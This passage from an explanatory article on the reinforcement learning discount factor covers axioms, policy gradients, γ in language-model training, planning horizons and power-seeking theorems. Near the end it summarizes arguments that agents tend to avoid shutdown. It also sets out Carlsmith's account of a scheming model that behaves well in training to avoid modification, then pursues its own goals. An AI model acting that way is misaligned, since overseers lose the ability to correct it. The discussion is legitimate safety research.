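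Dynamic consistency does most of the work. The agent's utilities before and after an action rank the same lotteries in the same order, and two expected-utility scales that do this can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So

utility before the action = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) × expected utility after it.

The reward is the shift in the zero point, and the discount factor is the change of unit. The first six axioms don't require the discount factor to be less than 1 or the same for every action. The seventh requires discounting only in the long run, so some factors can exceed 1, similar to Stachurski and Zhang's eventual discounting.

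Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier ruled out discount factors above 1. They required every conceivable sequence of events to have a utility, with all utilities bounded, and repeating an event with a factor above 1 would break the bound. Pitis rejects this requirement because some sequences can't occur. For example, a chess player doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

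Another of Pitis's theorems supports the convenience view. For any fixed γ below 1, there are rewards that make the designer's best policy optimal and give it the right utility in every state. In the cliff example, the rewards for γ = 0.9 do this, since the best plan from the high path is still to jump twice immediately. We therefore can't infer a designer's γ from optimal behaviour alone. But calculating these rewards requires already knowing the optimal utilities, and an agent that doesn't find the best policy may rank the others wrongly.

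### Reading γ from a designer's choices

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals a sum of rewards can express. They start from preferences over lotteries on finite histories (sequences of observations and actions). They add one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four standard ones. It requires that putting a step t in front of two histories, A and B, multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t).

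The axiom can be tested with lotteries. If γ(t) = 1/2, the designer must be indifferent between these two:

- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A

If γ(t) = 1, the chances are equal, and the designer doesn't mind which history comes later. Taking B to be an empty history with a utility of 0 turns the axiom into

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

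where r(t) is the utility of t alone. Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any such sum satisfies all five axioms.

The result excludes some goals that people have. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and 1. If it wants a high average total but also dislikes variance strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Its preference at the second step depends on the first reward, which violates temporal γ-indifference. Adding the earlier reward to the state can fix this. The goal of maximizing one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

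On this account γ is a property of the goal, and a designer could in principle measure it by finding the odds that produce indifference. The measurement would have to be precise. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream by more than 10%. The axioms also hold with γ(t) = 1 at every step. They show how to represent a preference for earlier rewards but don't justify having one. A designer who doesn't mind which of two histories comes later needs some other reason to set γ = 0.99.

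### When the agent can't use every policy

Naik and colleagues argue that in tasks that never end, discounting doesn't define a best policy unless the agent can represent every policy. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value from every state. This definition works when the agent can choose an action separately for each state, but in large problems the agent's neural network or other approximation can represent only some policies.

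Suppose the agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, and its network can't tell them apart, so it has to act the same way in both. Action x pays 3 in A and nothing in B. Action y pays nothing in A and 2 in B. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average of the two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always y | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |

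Always choosing x is better from A, and always choosing y is better from B. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a higher probability of x raises the value from A and lowers the value from B. So the usual definition only partially orders the policies, and here no available policy is best from both states. With γ above 2/3, x is better from both states, but the conflict returns if y's payment is close enough to 3.

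One way to get a single score for each policy is to average its discounted values over the states it visits. Let d(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s in the long run. If the starting state has distribution d, so does the next state. Averaging both sides of the Bellman equation over d therefore gives

average value = gain + γ × average value,

so the average value is gain/(1−γ). In the table, this is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and 1/0.5 = 2. The result holds for every γ below 1 if the policy has a single recurrent class. Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number and so can't change their order. The discount factor has dropped out of the objective, leaving the average reward.

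### The fixed-start reply

The natural reply is to score each policy by its discounted value from a fixed distribution of starting states. This gives every policy one number, so any two can be compared. If the agent always starts in B and γ = 0.5, always choosing y is best.

Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it for tasks that never end, because it gives too much importance to the start of the agent's life, and the agent may never see its starting states again. With γ = 0.99, the first 1,000 steps carry more than 99.99% of the weight, even if the agent runs for a million steps. Choosing some other fixed set of states has a similar problem, since the designer would have to tell the agent which states matter, and the score would measure performance on a task that starts in those states.

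The reply refutes the literal claim in their paper's title, that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem, because it is one when the starting distribution is fixed. Their answer concerns whether that problem is worth solving, which depends on the task. The fixed-start objective is exactly right if the process really halts with probability 1−γ at each step and then restarts, but it is hard to defend for a data centre's cooling system that runs for years.

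The example also shows a problem that the reply omits. The agent that starts in B chooses y, but one step later it is in A, where x has the higher value, so it would switch to x if it chose again by the same rule. Under exponential weights, an agent sticks to its plan if it can choose a separate action in each state, but it may not if its policies are restricted. Ranking policies by average reward avoids this problem because each policy has the same average from both states.

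### The weight that the code leaves out

To increase the discounted value from a fixed start, a policy gradient method should change the policy's parameters in the direction

E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where ψ(s, a) is the change in parameters that makes action a more likely in state s, and Q is the discounted action value. Discounting enters twice, once inside Q and once as the weight γᵗ on step t. Most programs leave out the weight. With γ = 0.99, it would reduce the influence of step 500 to about 0.7% of that of the first step, so the agent would learn almost nothing from late states.

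Without the weight, the update generally isn't the gradient of the discounted score. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, show that it need not be the gradient of anything. In their example, an agent continues from a first state to a second with probability p, and there collects a reward of 1 with probability q. Each probability has its own parameter. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which the probabilities change with their parameters, the two components of the update are

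γp′q and pq′.

If these were the slopes of a single function, the derivative of the first slope with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of the second slope with respect to the first parameter. Those derivatives are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only if γ = 1.

The update can also lead to the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, γ = 0 and the same parameter controls the agent's choice in every state. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second, action 1 gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best whether γ = 0, where its return is 1, or there is no discounting, where its return is 99. But the update uses only the immediate rewards, which favour action 1 by 2 in the first state and action 2 by 4 in the second. Because it gives both states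 equal weight, it moves the policy towards always choosing action 2. The correct gradient for γ = 0 would leave out the second state, and the undiscounted gradient would include the 100.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight omitted the weight, but only one of the eight papers that introduced them acknowledged the omission. An October 2026 revision limits the theorem to updates that sum the terms from whole episodes of the current policy. Several of the eight algorithms use other kinds of updates, for example ones that reuse old data. Proximal policy optimization improves a separate objective for each batch of data, and that objective does have a gradient.

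*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. This fits what the programs do. They count late states as fully as early ones and use γ only to shorten the stretch of rewards that they credit to each action, which makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias. Discounting in these programs is therefore a convenience, even where the accompanying paper states a discounted objective.

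### Better plans from a shorter horizon

If γ is only a tool, setting it below its value in the true objective might produce better results by that objective. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) found such a case in the video game Tetris, where the natural γ is 1 because a completed line counts the same whenever the player removes it. They trained players with a form of value iteration that approximates the values from a few features of the board, with ten training runs for each γ, and tested each player on 100 games. Players trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves, removed just over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 for players trained with γ = 1, where the horizon is the whole game.

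Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into the error from solving a problem with the wrong discount factor, which grows as γ falls, and the error from approximating the values, which shrinks. In an example with a true γ of 0.9, the bound on their sum is lowest near 0.8. But they show that such bounds can be far too pessimistic when γ is close to 1, so reducing the bound doesn't prove that the policy improves.

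They suggest a second explanation, based on how rarely rewards arrive. A Tetris board is 10 squares wide and each piece has 4 squares, so completing a line takes 2.5 moves on average, while approximation errors arise on every move. Lowering γ should therefore reduce the errors more than it distorts the returns. The theoretical case is much less clear than the Tetris result, because their calculation, for a true γ of 0.99, predicts a benefit only if the approximation error is at least 0.4, on a scale where guessing the same value for every state scores 0.5.

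Errors in a model can have the same effect. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if they were exact. Planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can then give a better policy, because it reduces the number of policies the planner might choose and so how closely it can fit noise in the data. At γ = 0, for example, the plan depends only on immediate rewards, so errors in the transition probabilities can't affect it. A shorter horizon helps more when there is less data.

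### Why very low values fail

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, treat γ purely as a setting to tune. They judge each policy by its undiscounted reward over a limited time. In one of their small tasks, an agent has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. With a high γ, it goes for the large one first and runs out of time. With a low γ, it collects the small one on the way and gets both. In another task, it has to accept a small loss to reach a large gain, and a high γ is better. A third task is best solved with a γ in between.

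Learning with a low γ often fails in practice, even when the best discounted policy is also the best undiscounted one. To find out why, van Seijen and colleagues used a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. Moving towards the reward is best at every γ. With a separate value for each state, Q-learning found this policy at every γ they tried. When neighbouring states shared features, it failed if γ was below some threshold, and more sharing raised that threshold.

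Van Seijen and colleagues propose that a low γ causes trouble because the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, varies so much between states. With γ = 0.5, a reward 40 steps away has about a trillionth of its full value, so an approximation error that is harmless near the reward can exceed the difference in value between actions far from it. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the gaps 100 times larger, didn't help, and adding 100 to every value, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values, didn't hurt. Both results are evidence against the common explanation that a low γ makes the gaps too small.

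Their remedy is to learn the logarithms of the values, which makes the gaps more even. This removed the failures on the chain. They then added it to DQN, a Q-learning agent with a neural network, and tuned both versions on six Atari games. The best γ was 0.99 for the original and 0.96 for the new version, which performed strongly across 55 games. Setting γ to 0.5 or 0.1 still gave no improvement, so uneven gaps may not be the only problem.

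### What a lower γ does to the data

Later work identifies what a lower γ replaces. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study temporal-difference learning, which moves V(s) by a multiple of r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the true factor is 0.99 and the program uses 0.9. Multiplying the bracket by 1.1 gives

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s).

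This is the update for the true γ, with the larger rewards, a step size smaller by the same factor, and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Statisticians call this regularization and use it to stop a model from fitting noise. In tests on 1,000 random grid worlds, a lower γ gave clearly better value estimates when data was scarce, and an ordinary penalty on large values worked about as well. Both helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

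In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) explain why uneven data is a problem for an agent that plans with an estimated model. They prove that planning with discount factor (1−ε)γ gives the same optimal policy as planning with γ after replacing a share ε of every estimated transition distribution with one common distribution. The common distribution adds εγ times the same average value to every action in every state. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so this term can be removed, leaving the original estimated model with the lower discount factor (1−ε)γ.

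Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 replaces about 9% of each estimate with the common distribution, however much data lies behind it. This is equivalent to adding 100 imaginary observations from that distribution for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times, but only one for an action it has tried 10 times. The correction is strongest where the data is most reliable, the opposite of what a designer would want. In experiments by Rathnam and colleagues, adding the same number of imaginary observations for every action worked better than lowering γ. They also develop methods that set the strength separately for each state and action, so that a designer can guard against scarce data while planning with the true γ.

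## What discount factor are language models trained with?

Most developers set the discount factor, γ, to 1, which means no discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning use this value and that researchers rarely try others. Elsewhere in deep reinforcement learning, designers typically fix γ at 0.99 or 0.995, according to *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

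### Text generation as an MDP

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Yang and colleagues describe this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. So transitions are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Usually the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if it doesn't.

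A length limit of H tokens makes every policy proper in the stochastic shortest path sense, so γ = 1 is safe. With a final reward of 0 or 1, the undiscounted value of a state is the probability that the model will answer correctly from that state. The return only counts rewards up to the end of the episode, so even γ = 1 gives no weight to anything after it.

In principle, H sweeps of value iteration from zero would give the exact values, because text only gets longer and so no state can recur. But there are too many states to sweep, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token texts. Developers use policy gradient methods instead.

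An agent that uses tools or plays a game produces many responses in one episode, with feedback after each. *Stratagem* (2026) treats each response, or turn, as a single action, partly because dividing credit for one final reward among thousands of tokens is hard. The discount factor then applies once per turn, however long the turn is. If turns average 500 tokens, γ = 0.95 per turn is about γ = 0.9999 per token. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the usual choice is again γ = 1, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes.

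### What a lower γ does to a single reward

Suppose an answer has T tokens and earns a reward R on the last one. Seen from the first token, the return is

G = γᵀ⁻¹R.

With γ = 1, this is R, whatever the length. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.905 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.368 if it has 10,000. The model would then get a higher expected return from a 1,000-token method that works 41% of the time than from a 10,000-token method that always works. The usual γ of 0.99 would be far too low here, since it would reduce the value of a correct 1,000-token answer to about 0.00004.

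A lower γ thus penalizes longer answers. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to shorten answers, since long ones take more time and memory, but they say the idea is largely unexplored. Developers who want shorter answers mostly keep γ = 1 and change the reward, for example by giving no reward for answers above a cutoff or by subtracting a penalty that grows with length.

### Accuracy first, brevity second

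Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tried discounting itself. Let p be a policy's probability of answering correctly, L the average length of its correct answers, and ε = 1 − γ. A correct answer of τ tokens is worth (1 − ε)^(τ−1), which is close to 1 − ε(τ − 1) when ε is small. Wrong answers are worth nothing. Averaging over all answers gives

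J = p[1 − ε(L − 1)] + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ε²(H − 1)(H − 2)/2 in size. As γ approaches 1, the terms with ε vanish and p alone determines the ranking, unless two policies have the same p. The one with the lower L then wins. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

This guarantee covers only tokens that contribute nothing to accuracy. At any fixed γ, the model may also drop tokens that help a little. With γ = 0.9999, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least about a tenth, for example from 80% to 88.4%. The approximation is also accurate only when ε is small compared with 1/H. At γ = 0.9999 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the remainder could be as large as 0.08.

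Ayoub and colleagues describe discounting as a small penalty per token. But such a penalty would also push the model to shorten its wrong answers, which discounting doesn't do because the length of a wrong answer doesn't appear in J.

They trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score was

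γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format),

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

A model trained to be brief can also learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalized each policy for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They also sampled more answers in the discounted runs where necessary, so that shorter answers didn't mean less training data. They chose γ by lowering it until accuracy on the training problems began to fall.

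| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
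| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. The large gains on AMC 2023 are less impressive because that test has only a few dozen problems. Accuracy held up partly because Ayoub and colleagues reported results for the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could make them less accurate. All of these answers are short compared with those of current reasoning models.

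The expansion does not account for the normalization in standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,100. At γ = 0.9999 they score 0.905 and 0.896, but after normalization they are as far apart as a correct answer and a wrong one would be. At γ = 0.999999 the result is almost the same. So in groups where every answer is correct, moving γ closer to 1 barely weakens the pressure to be brief, even though brevity is only a tie-breaker in J.

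### Fewer turns in a guessing game

Discounting by turn rewards an agent for finishing in fewer turns. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. Without discounting, a correct guess is worth the same on any turn the game allows. Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer turns and brought it close to binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. Liu and colleagues take log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 turns as the optimum, but binary search needs exactly six guesses in the worst case and about 4.9 on average.

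They couldn't run this experiment with GRPO in its usual form. GRPO scores an answer by comparing it with others that start from the same point. This is easy when the task is one question and one answer, but scoring every turn of a longer interaction this way would mean sampling several continuations from each turn, then several more from each turn of those, so the number of samples would grow exponentially. Most developers avoid this by treating the whole interaction as one action with one total score, which gives every turn the same credit and in effect sets γ to 1. To get efficient behaviour, some of them adjust the maximum number of turns rather than γ.

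Liu and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method that gives each turn its own discounted return, counting only rewards from that turn on. They standardized these returns across the whole training batch. This approach works with any γ and with rewards after every turn.

Ayoub and colleagues showed experimentally that GRPO can still take account of length if the designer multiplies the whole score by a power of γ. The designer could do the same with the number of turns. This would favour shorter interactions, but it couldn't give an early turn less credit than a later one in the same interaction.

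The evidence is less clear for models that use tools to solve mathematics problems. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, let a model write and run code over at most three turns and tried four values of γ. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. They conclude that 0.9 is best, but the scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a version that also lacked partial credit for wrong answers, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of discounting. In another comparison, without partial credit, adding discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

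### The case for leaving the final reward alone

In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) argue that training language models effectively requires γ = 1. Often a response can be judged correct or incorrect only once it is complete, so discounting suppresses the signal that training depends on. They also reject starting with a lower γ and raising it to 1 during training, because the scale of the rewards would keep changing.

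The strength of the suppression depends on γ and on the algorithm. A correct 1,000-token answer loses nearly all its value at γ = 0.99 but only about a tenth at γ = 0.9999. In GRPO, if all the answers in a group have the same length, discounting shrinks their correctness scores by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Discounting in GRPO therefore mainly penalizes answers that are longer than others in their group.

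Setting γ = 1 has a theoretical cost, as Li and colleagues prove. Trust region policy optimization, the predecessor of proximal policy optimization, guarantees that no update makes the policy worse, provided that the new policy stays close enough to the old one. In their version of the guarantee, the share of probability that an update may shift between actions in any state is at most

(1 − γ)/(8γ).

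This is about 0.13% at γ = 0.99 and 0.00125% at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1 it is zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to the policy. Practical methods still limit how far the policy moves, but designers have to choose the limit by experiment.

### Long tasks

The strongest evidence against discounting comes from agents that need dozens of turns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. A program checks the result, including whether each of the other alarms is off. Ma and colleagues ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share that passed. They gave a further reward for completing the task. Each attempt could last up to 50 turns.

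They then compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 in the part of the method that gives each turn its own credit. Removing the discount raised the share of test tasks completed from 68.5% to 71.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the 9-billion one, and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the 35-billion one. The smallest model's gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the other two gains are clearly larger.

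Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing, such as one that only looks something up, delays every later reward by one turn, which lowers the credit of each earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted value of those rewards. At γ = 0.95, the tax is 5% of that value per added turn, even if the agent needed the information. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups, compared with 5% to 16% when Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1.

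The 9-billion-parameter model did learn to use fewer turns, and it lost the most on tasks that needed many:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. There the discount only affects how successful attempts rank against each other, which is its tie-breaking role in the expansion near γ = 1. The 4-billion-parameter model did as well as before, but the 9-billion-parameter model still fell from 78.2% to 73.6%. A likely reason is that one network handles all the tasks. The all-success groups come mostly from easier tasks, and brevity learned on those can carry over to tasks that need more steps.

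These results are compatible with the savings in mathematics, because the two experiments chose γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that left accuracy intact, while Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1. At 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 turns, shorter than the 31 that the undiscounted 9-billion-parameter model used on hard tasks. A value such as 0.999 might reduce the number of turns with little loss of accuracy, but an agent's designer would have to test it on the longest tasks as well as the average ones.

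## Does the discount factor set how far ahead an agent plans?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the textbook account that an agent with γ near zero is short-sighted. This is true of an agent that follows an optimal policy, although γ only reduces the weight of distant rewards and doesn't set a cutoff beyond which the agent ignores them. For a trained agent, γ is a setting of the training algorithm, and the agent may end up planning more or less far ahead than γ suggests.

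### How the weight spreads over time

The first n steps account for 1 − γⁿ of the total discounted weight. Half the weight falls in the first 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and in the first 693 at γ = 0.999. How long that is depends on what counts as a step. Sixty-nine steps are a few sentences if each step is a token, a long working session if each is a turn, and more than two months if each is a day.

A large enough reward can outweigh any delay. A reward R that is k steps away beats a reward of 1 now whenever γᵏR > 1. At γ = 0.99, R must be above about 100 at 459 steps away and above about 23,000 at 1,000 steps. Permanent improvements count for more because they add reward at every later step. An extra 1 per step forever, starting in 100 steps, is worth about 37 now.

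If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounting limits how much distant rewards can affect a decision today. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards from step 459 onward add up to less than 1, so they are never worth giving up a reward of 1 today. They could still be worth giving up a reward of 0.001, as could rewards that start as late as step 1,145.

An agent that maximizes average reward has no such limit. It will give up a reward of a million now for a permanent gain of 0.001 per step, although recovering the loss takes a billion steps. It is also indifferent to whether the gain starts on the next step or a billion steps later.

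Raising the discount factor γ doesn't always move an agent's choices towards later rewards. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large γ, and the right branch is best in between. This can happen when the left branch gives more reward immediately and in the long run, but less in the medium term.

The effect of γ is easiest to see in agents that use it to plan before each action. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also values information. In two of the tasks, an agent does best by making several observations before it commits to a choice. At γ = 0.9 the two planners behaved identically, making about two observations in the first task and six in the second. At γ = 0.99 the planner that values information succeeded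 more often than the reward-only planner, by 22 percentage points in the first task and 7 in the second, and its advantage was similar without discounting. In a third task, which doesn't need as many observations, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

### Power-seeking and γ

Some researchers expect capable agents to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goals, because both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned this into theorems about MDPs. They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

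POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V∗(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the remaining total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected larger of two draws. Neither figure depends on γ. But if the agent has to come straight back from the other state, the power falls from 2/3 at γ near 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1.

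Several of the theorems hold for every γ. Suppose every future open to an agent after it goes left has a step-for-step copy among the futures open to it after it goes right. If a reward function favours left, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours right. So, under a further condition on how the states connect, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's values among the states as going left is.

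Few environments have such exact symmetries. The theorem behind the claim about shutdown needs much less symmetry, but it assumes that the agent maximizes average reward, so only where the agent can end up matters, not how long it takes to get there. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while a player who stays alive could end up in thousands of places. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most rearrangements of a reward function.

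A small example shows what discounting changes. An agent can shut down immediately, or walk through a corridor of k states and then settle in the best of three rooms. Every state's reward is again uniform between 0 and 1, and an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown state's reward for ever. With average reward, shutdown is optimal only if it pays more than all three rooms, which has a probability of 1/4. With discounting, the rooms carry only γᵏ of the weight and the corridor carries the rest. The best of three rooms pays 3/4 on average and a corridor state pays 1/2, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is

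1/2 − γᵏ/4.

For a corridor of 100 states, this is about 0.27 at γ = 0.999, 0.41 at γ = 0.99 and almost exactly 0.5 at γ = 0.9.

The tendency can reverse with other rewards. Suppose nine in ten states have rewards within 0.001 of 1 and the rest have rewards near zero. At γ = 0.9, shutdown is then optimal about 90% of the time, because a long corridor nearly always contains some low-reward states near its start. With average reward, shutdown is still optimal 25% of the time.

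Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, but only conjecture that optimal policies at γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources. Blackwell's theorem supports part of this conjecture, because it extends the average-reward results to any γ high enough for the given reward function. As in the corridor, this threshold depends partly on how long the extra options take to yield reward.

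These theorems all count the reward functions for which an action is part of an optimal policy, so they don't show which policy a learning algorithm will find. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a state has an astronomically large number of actions, and two of them lead to different places that the agent can't otherwise reach. This state offers a lot of power by the definition above, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two actions, just as a person has little real power to win a lottery even though some ticket would win it. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

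### Goals that outlast the episode

In training, γ sets how quickly the weight of later rewards falls, and rewards after the episode ends don't count. Developers mostly train language models with γ = 1, so the end of the episode is usually the only limit. The trained policy has its own horizon, which is how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect what the agent does.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that this last horizon could be much longer than the other two. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period in which an action's consequences can influence the updates to the model. If training lasts six months, no update can penalize a model for ignoring what happens in the seventh, but the model could still come to care about it. Suppose a model gets a reward for each gold coin it collects within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in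 those ten minutes may earn the same reward as one that wants as many as possible over all time, and training might produce the second because its goal is simpler. Developers might also encourage long-term goals deliberately, such as by rewarding actions that look good for a company's long-term profit.

Carlsmith offers evolution as a precedent. It has been running for only a few billion years, yet it has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

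One reply is that training will remove a long-term goal when it conflicts with reward. A model that gives up coins now to have more after the ten minutes gets less reward, so the updates make this behaviour less likely. That works only if such conflicts come up in training and the training penalizes small losses of reward. Even then, a model that understands its situation might collect the coins on time to avoid being modified, and pursue its long-term goal once it is free to do so. Carlsmith calls a model that seeks reward in order to gain power later a schemer. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show that a model's goals stop at the end of the episode. The argument also doesn't establish how often training would produce goals that extend past it.

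A different argument is that the objective's horizon may not carry over to the policy at all. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. In a policy gradient method, rewards determine which actions become more likely, and the resulting network may reliably complete its task without pursuing reward itself. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. During training, γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. If Turner is right, there is no particular reason to expect a network trained with γ = 0.99 to discount whatever it pursues by 1% per step.

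Carlsmith agrees that a model needn't have reward as its goal, but thinks goals close to reward are a natural guess, because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour. Varied training would also tend to expose and penalize goals that differ from reward. Turner's argument is also limited to policy gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization. A program like AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves for the best predicted result, does use its objective when it acts. If the search discounts later rewards, γ directly affects how far ahead the program looks, as it did for the planners that had to decide how many observations to make.

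### Cooperation with γ = 0

An agent can also act as if it cared about later rewards when training explicitly ignores them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
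|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is optimal if γ is above 1/2. All the agents used γ = 0, so they should have learned to defect.

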